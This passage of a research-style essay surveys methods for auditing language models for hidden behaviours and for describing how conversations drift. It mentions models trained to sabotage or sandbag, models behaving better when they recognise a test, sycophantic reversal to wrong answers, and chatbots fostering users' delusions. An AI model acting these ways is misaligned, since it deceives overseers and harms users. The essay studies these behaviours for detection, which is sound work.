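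These prompting tools are also not available to everyone. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) classes a method as black-box if it only puts tokens into the model and samples its output. That includes having the model complete a user's message, which standard services don't offer. Someone with only a chat window is therefore closer to the 35.5% condition than to the 58% condition.

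Other comparisons gave different results. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They also describe an agent from Minder and colleagues that compared a model's activations before and after a round of training. It identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. But this method needs the earlier version of the model, and narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces.

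Auditing is easier when the model doesn't hide anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless ones. With so few models, the 95% bounds allow a true detection rate as low as 37%, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$, and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, since $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$.

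### Predicting the effect of an edit

Planted behaviours may differ from those that models pick up in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`. Its explanation gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused the mistake.

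An automated system carried out thousands of such investigations, each with 5 to 15 edits. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15.

Some versions of the predictor could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. None of them improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another model optimised the predictor's use of the tools overnight.

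The predictor did use the tools' output. In the `randomNum` case, a description of the activations mentioned a random integer between min and max, which helped it identify the cause. In other cases, the output misled it. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were normally visible in the transcript already. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

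This is strong evidence about reading activations but little evidence about changing them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment. The test also favours transcripts in one respect, since all its questions are about how a change in the text affects behaviour. Anyone who can sample from the model can answer such questions without a prediction.

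Anthropic often uses tools like these in its system cards, where no such check is available. On the company's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss claims from recent cards, including one that a model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehaviour. They argue that such complex behaviour might have clearer internal representations than a simple coding mistake. But these claims often imply something about causes, for example that the model would have acted differently if it had not thought its action was legitimate.

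They advise treating causal claims based only on these tools as suggestive and, where possible, confirming them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the internal tools added.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

The two approaches could be usefully combined to study models that recognise tests. A researcher can suppress the model's representation of being tested and measure whether its behaviour changes. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, suppressing one feature made a Claude model less likely to remark on the test. Fewer remarks alone would not show that a model had stopped suspecting a test, because it could stop mentioning its suspicion and still act on it.

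The researcher would therefore count harmful actions as well. She would also need a version of the scenario without the clues that reveal the test, and a comparison with an equally large change in a random direction. Here are invented results, given as the share of runs with a harmful action:

| Change to the activations | Scenario with clues | Scenario without clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 9% |
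| Representation of being tested suppressed | 8% | 9% |
| Equally large change in a random direction | 3% | 10% |

In this example, suppression raises the rate in the recognisable test almost to the rate in the test without clues, where suppression has no effect. This would suggest that the model had behaved better because it noticed the test. If suppression raised the rate in both columns, it might just be making the model less careful.

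Testers need to steer the model only because they can't always remove every clue. They could use the second column to check the method on a few scenarios, then apply the method to others that they can't make realistic. For each new kind of scenario, they would need some check that the direction still measures the same thing.

### No comparison yet for long conversations

None of these comparisons was mainly meant to test how auditors handle long conversations. In AuditBench, the sample conversations used for training had only two turns, while the automated test conversations had up to 15. The agent could talk to a model for longer, but the tools that read activations used single prompts. Karvonen and colleagues measured how editing the prompt changes the behaviour that follows, but did not trace the effect over later turns.

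One of AuditBench's hidden behaviours closely resembles drift, because the model becomes much more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on. Summaries of the test conversations described the growing enthusiasm directly, but agents that read them mistook it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. Activations from a single opening prompt might not have helped, since the enthusiasm develops only over later turns.

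Reading activations over a whole conversation produces far more data than an auditor can examine. In a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers note that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, so they tried averaging the residual stream over the tokens in each message before extracting features. For a conversation of 100 messages, with 200 tokens per message and 50 active features per token, averaging reduces a million feature activations to about 5,000, assuming each average also has 50 active features.

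Averaging should work well for a gradual change in tone, but it could hide a brief event, such as the model switching from "not prime" to "prime". A researcher could use the averages to find the messages where something changes, then examine those token by token.

A fair test for long conversations would use some models whose hidden behaviour begins only after about ten turns and some unmodified models. One group of auditors would have transcripts and could fork the sessions. A second group could also read activations at every turn, and a third could both read and change them. All three would have the same budget, including the cost of running the tools. The researchers would compare how many hidden behaviours each group found, how accurately it identified the turn at which each one began, and how often it wrongly reported hidden behaviour in an unmodified model.

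## Whether the vocabulary for conversations lags behind

An auditor who finds that a model changed at turn 12 has to describe the change in words that another auditor would use in the same way. Kelly argues that existing accounts of language models don't supply the words. They lack the terms even to ask whether a mode of behaviour, such as refusing or apologising, is harder to leave than to enter, and more data wouldn't help. The argument runs roughly like this:

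1. Researchers describe what a model does as repeated draws from a probability distribution, as the operation of circuits, or as a series of mental states such as beliefs.
2. None of these descriptions has a term for the cost of moving from one mode to another.
3. Without such a term, researchers can't ask whether leaving a mode costs more than entering it.
4. Researchers should add a new level of explanation when it lets them ask questions that the existing levels can't express.
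5. They therefore need a *trajectory level*, which treats generation as a path through a landscape with stable regions and barriers between them.

### Can the existing accounts express the question?

The language of probability can express the cost of leaving a mode quite easily. Let $M$ be a mode, such as formal writing, and $x$ a conversation in which the model is already in it. A researcher fixes a series of casual user messages $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ and counts how many it takes before the model is at least as likely to write casually:

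$$n_{\text{out}} = \min\{n : P(M \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_n) \le 0.5\}$$

She defines $n_{\text{in}}$ the same way, with formal messages in a casual conversation. If leaving takes six messages and entering takes two, leaving is three times as hard by this measure. The formula uses only conditional probabilities, which belong to the first of the three accounts.

Kelly's own proposal also suggests that an account based on conditional probabilities can express the asymmetry coefficient described earlier. The coefficient should be about 1 if a model only draws from those probabilities, and the account couldn't predict that value if it couldn't express the coefficient. Behavioural researchers have also already counted transitions. In the two-state chain for refusals, models began refusing after 33% of non-refusals but stopped after only 10% of refusals. The gap may only show that most of the requests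 were harmful, but researchers didn't need a new level of explanation to measure it.

The claim about circuits is more convincing. A circuit is described as turning inputs into outputs, and that description doesn't include a mode that a model enters or leaves. But the coefficient relies on a probe and on steering, both standard tools of research on model internals, so researchers who study circuits could already measure it.

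Kelly concedes that dynamical vocabulary already exists "in fragmented form" and presents the contribution as integrating the fragments. This leaves the more modest claim that one framework would serve researchers better than scattered terms. Similarly, physicists can define temperature through the motion of molecules, but the word is still very useful. Kelly makes a similar point with the philosopher Mark Bedau's *weak emergence*, in which a large-scale pattern follows from small-scale facts but can't be derived from them in practice. That would make a trajectory level of description useful, but Kelly claims it is necessary.

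Its usefulness depends on whether conversations have stable regions and barriers. Kelly offers some theoretical grounds for expecting them. In 2021, Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention is mathematically equivalent to a retrieval step in a modern Hopfield network, a model of memory in which a state moves towards the nearest stored pattern. Mathematicians have also shown that token vectors in simplified transformers gather into clusters, which can last for a long time before they merge. Both results describe what happens as vectors pass through the layers, and Kelly acknowledges that the Hopfield result doesn't extend to generation over many tokens. Applying either result to a conversation is harder still, because a conversation also includes a user.

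Behavioural measurements of a model's personality vary a lot with the wording of the prompt, which seems to count against stable regions. Kelly suggests that refusal may occupy a deep region and personality a shallow one. That may be true, but unless someone measures depth separately, both stable and unstable behaviour will fit the theory.

### Five tests for a useful term

A term can exist and still be of little use. These five questions help to separate useful terms from suggestive ones:

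- Is the definition exact enough to settle whether a given case counts?
- Is there a procedure for measuring the thing?
- Do independent observers, or independent runs of the procedure, agree?
- Does the term apply to different models in the same way?
- Can researchers change the thing and observe the effects they predicted?

The table applies them to three terms for model internals and four for conversations. The evidence comes from earlier sections, except for a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, cited by Kelly, in which sparse autoencoders trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features.

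| Term | Definition | Measurement | Agreement | Different models | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Disputed | Sparse autoencoders | Poor; about 30% of features recur between runs | Needs a new dictionary for each model | Yes |
| Circuit | Fairly exact | Patching, attribution graphs | Several circuits can fit one behaviour | Rarely compared | Yes |
| Direction | Exact | Probes, differences between averages | Depends on the training examples | Same method, new direction for each model | Yes, but the effect can change during a conversation |
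| Drift | Several, with different starting points | Several, which may disagree | Rarely checked against people | Yes, in very different amounts | Reminders, capping |
| Persistence | Exact | Rates after different earlier replies | Rarely checked against people | Similar in open and closed models | Editing earlier replies |
| Resistance | At least four meanings | Turns until a flip, log odds | 88% between a judge model and one person | Yes, but rankings change with the task | Steering, for refusal |
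| Attractor | Exact in mathematics, loose for conversations | Common endings, rarely a return after a disturbance | Hardly tested | Endings differ between models | Few attempts |

No term passes every test. The terms for internals do better on interventions than the terms for conversations, as expected, since research on internals requires interventions. The two groups overlap on definitions, because "persistence" is about as exact as "direction" and more exact than "feature". Agreement is weak in both groups.

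The comparison even makes "direction" look better than it should, because any list of numbers of the right length is a direction, so the bare term is bound to pass the first test. Researchers usually want to talk about a *truth* direction or an *empathy* direction, and it is hard to show that the added word is justified. The chakra conversation showed how a direction can keep its exact definition while its label stops fitting.

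### Terms from the study of human talk

The table leaves out the older vocabulary of *conversation analysis*, which studies recordings of ordinary talk turn by turn. In 1974, Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson published *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, which sets out rules for who speaks next. The current speaker can select the next one, for instance by asking someone a question. Otherwise anyone may start, and if nobody does, the current speaker may go on. Researchers still use this work to study language models. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), for example, cites it in a study of models that talk to each other.

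An *adjacency pair* is two turns that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Once someone asks a question, an answer becomes relevant, and people notice if none comes. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) applies the concepts of adjacency pairs, turn-taking and repair to work with language models.

*Repair* is how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) divides it into three parts: the trouble source, the initiation (a signal that something is wrong) and the completion. Either speaker can initiate or complete a repair. In most settings, people prefer to let speakers correct themselves.

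Dialogue researchers also label each message with a *dialogue act*, which is what the speaker does by saying it, such as asking, asserting, agreeing or apologising. There is even an international standard for these labels, ISO 24617-2. Here is the session about 91 in all three vocabularies:

| Turn | Adjacency pair | Repair | Dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and answer | None | Question; answer with a reason |
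| 2 | Objection and defence | The user initiates repair; the model keeps its answer | Disagreement; repeated assertion |
| 3 | Claim and rejection | The user offers a replacement answer; the model declines it | Assertion; apology and disagreement |
| 4 | Question and answer | The model completes the repair with the user's answer | Request for a yes or no; affirmative answer |

These labels describe the order of events better than a count of turns until a flip. They also distinguish the user's bare objection from their offer of another answer, which a researcher might want to test separately. But in conversation analysis, anything the speakers treat as a problem can be a trouble source, even if it is correct. The fourth turn is therefore a completed repair, although it replaces a true answer with a false one. A researcher who cares whether answers are true has to label that as well. The labels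 also don't record that the probability of a "yes" rises at turn 3, because the model still says "no".

### Repair with five models

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested repair on 2,511 school mathematics problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't, for example because a necessary number is missing. After each reply, the user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its particular answer, or suggested that the answer should be 36, which was never correct. The five models gave 76,665 second replies in total.

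On problems with an answer, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers but also about 72% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 kept only 57–69% of its correct answers and corrected 62–70% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek's openness to correction was expensive, because 95% of its first answers were right. In 1,000 such problems, it would lose about 290–410 correct answers and gain about 31–35. (The paper's appendix gives DeepSeek's accuracy after the follow-ups as 37%, but these rates imply at least 57%, so one set of figures is probably wrong.)

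Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers on solvable problems, whichever follow-up the user sent, but on the unanswerable ones it gave the number 36 in 1,127 replies, more than any other model. The vocabulary of repair helps here because it directs attention to the trouble source, which in an unanswerable problem is the question itself. A good reply would say that the question has no answer instead of choosing between two numbers.

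Even so, the terms don't fit models exactly. Lachenmaier and colleagues class all three follow-ups as *third-position* repair, in which a speaker clarifies their own earlier message after the reply reveals a misunderstanding. But "Are you sure?" questions the model's answer rather than clarifying the user's message, so it seems closer to *second-position* repair, which the next speaker initiates.

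For one of the labels, they also measured agreement between people. Two annotators read 100 answers to unanswerable problems and recorded whether each mentioned the problem with the question. *Cohen's kappa* corrects their rate of agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often they agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often each said "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.786, which is good. The classifier that then labelled the full dataset was less reliable, with an accuracy of 75%.

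### Measuring how speakers become more alike

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's style, a habit called *linguistic convergence*. It is relevant to drift, because a model that takes on an angry or mystical user's style may seem to change character. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured it with several simple scores. For the length of two messages, or how often each uses a class of words such as pronouns, the score is

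$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two values. If a user objects in 6 words and the model replies in 18, the match in length is $1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. Other scores count how many proper nouns the two messages share and how many words in the reply are new.

The researchers gave 16 models the opening of an existing dialogue and had them continue it in place of one speaker. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection written for learners of English. The researchers could then compare each of the model's replies with the original one. In 38 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the person had. In 30, it matched the length of the other speaker's message more closely. Models further trained as assistants generally matched the other speaker less closely, though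 they repeated proper nouns more often.

The human baseline is rather artificial, since screenwriters invented the film dialogue and it showed little convergence. The models were also continuing a dialogue between two people, so the results don't show how much an assistant adapts to its own user. Blevins and colleagues write in the abstract that larger models converge less, but report in the text that this trend was not significant.

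Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, studied grammar in longer conversations. They gave copies of GPT-4o 17 different styles and paired each with every other to discuss what makes a good day. They tested whether a grammatical construction in the second half of a conversation was more likely to have appeared in the partner's first half than in the first half of an unrelated conversation. In 124 conversations between the copies, the odds were about 22% higher for a construction of average frequency, compared with about 26% higher in a corpus of telephone calls between people.

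The two copies grew more alike throughout the conversation, so convergence is a kind of drift towards the partner. Some of the similarity could come from the subject, because two speakers who have started discussing breakfast may need similar constructions. Kandra and colleagues kept the general topic constant but note that word choice can affect grammar.

Convergence does well on most of the five tests. The definitions are exact, and a program can compute the scores for any model and for people. Neither study changed a user's style within an otherwise identical conversation, but forking the conversation would make that easy.

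### Codes for real chat logs

Convergence scores ignore most of what people care about in a conversation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) developed their own labels to study conversations that had harmed people. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the messages for which the model was known came from GPT-4o.

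The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, then reduced them to 28 over several rounds. Each code has a description and examples of messages that do and don't fit it. Gemini 3 Flash read every message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. To check these scores, three people labelled each of 560 messages. The table gives kappa for some of the codes.

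| Code | Agreement among people | Agreement between the tool and most of the people |
|---|---|---|
| The user expresses isolation | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| The chatbot claims feelings or sentience | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| The chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The chatbot facilitates violence | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| The chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| The chatbot stresses a platonic bond | 0.11 | 0.03 |

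There were only 20 messages per code, so the individual values are imprecise. Over all codes, kappa was 0.613 among people and 0.566 between the tool and most of the people. The second figure comes from an agreement rate of 77.9%, when chance alone would give about 48.9%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.779 - 0.489}{1 - 0.489} \approx 0.57$$

Some of the main results are less reliable than these averages suggest. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the chat in 37.5% of their messages. In the check, most of the human reviewers agreed with the tool on only 4 of the 13 messages it had flagged for this. If that held throughout the logs, the true rate would be nearer 12%. Half of the 560 messages checked were already flagged by the tool. Among the 280 that the researchers drew at random, the tool flagged 49 and the reviewers 25, so the tool may roughly double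 the rates overall. The counts for suicidal and violent thoughts are much more reliable, because two researchers checked every flagged message.

The study also measures which codes tend to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This doesn't show that the user's message caused the chatbot's response, because romantic messages cluster in certain conversations, where both speakers' messages would tend to occur close together anyway.

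The codes are far more specific than "drift", and people agree well on several of them. But each code applies to a single message, so none covers the spiral in the study's title, which is a pattern over a whole conversation or over months. Moore and colleagues state that their inventory describes what happened to these users and can't identify a delusional conversation.

### "Mechanistic", "feature" and "latent"

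If the vocabulary for conversations lags, it must lag behind something. The natural comparison is the vocabulary for model internals, but its users disagree about some of the basic terms. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that explains a model's output through causal mechanisms inside it
- any research that describes a model's activations or weights
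- any work from a particular community, which grew up around AI safety
- all research on interpreting AI, especially language models

A probe for whether a number is prime meets the second and fourth definitions but fails the first, because it doesn't show causation. Whether it meets the third depends on who built it. The term's history helps explain the confusion. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image classifiers from methods that highlight important pixels. When this research moved on to language models, an established group of language researchers had already been using probes and studying attention for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the new community often repeated the older one's findings and debates.

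*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to fix the term's meaning by limiting it to explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this means an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities in it, trace a continuous chain of causes and make testable predictions. The first condition excludes the sampling method and other properties of the wider system. Drift in a live conversation depends on sampling and on the user, so an explanation that met this definition could cover only part of the drift. The definition hasn't settled usage. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still describes the term's boundary as blurred and notes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic.

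The meaning of "feature" is harder to settle, because the disagreement is partly about how networks work. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes the weak claim that models represent some or many features as directions, for which there is good evidence, from the strong claim that they represent nearly all features this way. Much work with sparse autoencoders also assumes that each direction has one meaning that people can understand on its own.

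The essay gives several reasons for doubt. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine, one for each combination such as "red circle", which would describe the model less well. A network might also contain a direction that acts like a counter in a computer program, which has a clear job but corresponds to nothing in the text. To understand that direction, a researcher would have to know what the rest of the network does with it.

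A model may also know things without having a feature for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge *tacit*. A chess program can move its knights correctly because of how its parts work together, even if no single part stores the rule. A tendency to give in to irritated users could also be tacit. A researcher would then see it plainly in the transcripts but would not find it by searching a dictionary of features.

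"Latent" has even more meanings. In statistics, a latent variable is an unobserved cause of observed data. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders use "latent" for an entry in the dictionary. In AI safety, a latent goal is one that stays dormant until something triggers it. In Ko and Geiping's study of debates, the "latent space" wasn't inside the models being studied. Williams and colleagues want philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts, which suggests that the field doesn't yet have a finished vocabulary for the study of conversations to catch up with.

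### Terms that fail when one speaker is a model

Some terms for human talk assume things that aren't true of a model. The rules for turn-taking explain little in a typed chat, because the software gives the model a turn after every message. Neither side can talk over the other, and a pause before the reply usually reflects computing time rather than reluctance. Timing does matter when people speak to a model aloud. According to *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), speakers feel strong pressure to keep gaps short, and users may do extra work to keep a conversation going when a system is slow.

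Conversation analysis also assumes that when a speaker takes back a remark, the other person has still heard it. But when a ChatGPT user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply, the model continues from the new version alone, although the user has read both. Moore and colleagues found that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, so they had to choose one branch for analysis. If a user regenerates a reply until the model agrees with them, the final branch doesn't show this kind of pressure, and the usual terms for repair don't cover it.

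Other terms carry assumptions about the mind. Psychologists explain convergence partly by *priming*, in which hearing a construction briefly makes it easier to produce, and partly by cooperation between speakers. Kandra and colleagues deliberately avoid "priming" and "alignment" for GPT-4o and write "adaptation" instead, because similar behaviour doesn't show that the process behind it is similar. One difference is that the model has the exact words of the whole conversation as input, which no human speaker remembers. ("Alignment" would be a poor choice anyway, since in AI safety it means something else.)

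This problem affects "repair" less than it affects "misunderstanding", because a researcher can identify an objection and a changed answer from the text alone, without deciding whether the model understood anything.

### What still has no tested term

Kelly's asymmetry coefficient names the difference between entering and leaving a mode, but it still needs testing. By contrast, researchers can measure the hidden rise in the chance of a "yes" at turn 3 but have no agreed name for it.

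The most pressing gap is probably the spiral, in which a user and a model push each other further. It isn't simply drift, because both speakers change, and it isn't an attractor unless the conversation returns to the same state after a disturbance. A definition could start from how strongly each speaker responds to the other. Let $u_t$ be the strength of some quality in the user's message, such as belief in a secret mission, and $r_t$ its strength in the model's reply. In the simplest case,

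$$r_t = a\,u_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = b\,r_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_{t+1} = ab\,u_t$$

The conversation spirals if $ab$ is greater than 1. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.9$, the quality grows by 8% per turn and more than doubles in ten turns, even though the user always responds with a little less than the model expressed. With $a = 0.8$ instead, the quality fades. Real conversations would be noisier, and no quality can grow forever, but by this definition neither speaker's messages alone are enough to establish a spiral.

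Researchers can measure $a$ by forking a conversation and varying the user's message. Measuring $b$ is harder because it requires varying what people read, and researchers can't ethically send stronger delusional replies to vulnerable people. In separate work, Moore and colleagues are studying whether the user or the chatbot tends to drive delusional beliefs forward. With users' consent, a company could randomly replace some replies with calmer ones and compare what the users write next. That would estimate $b$ without giving any user a worse reply than they would otherwise have received.
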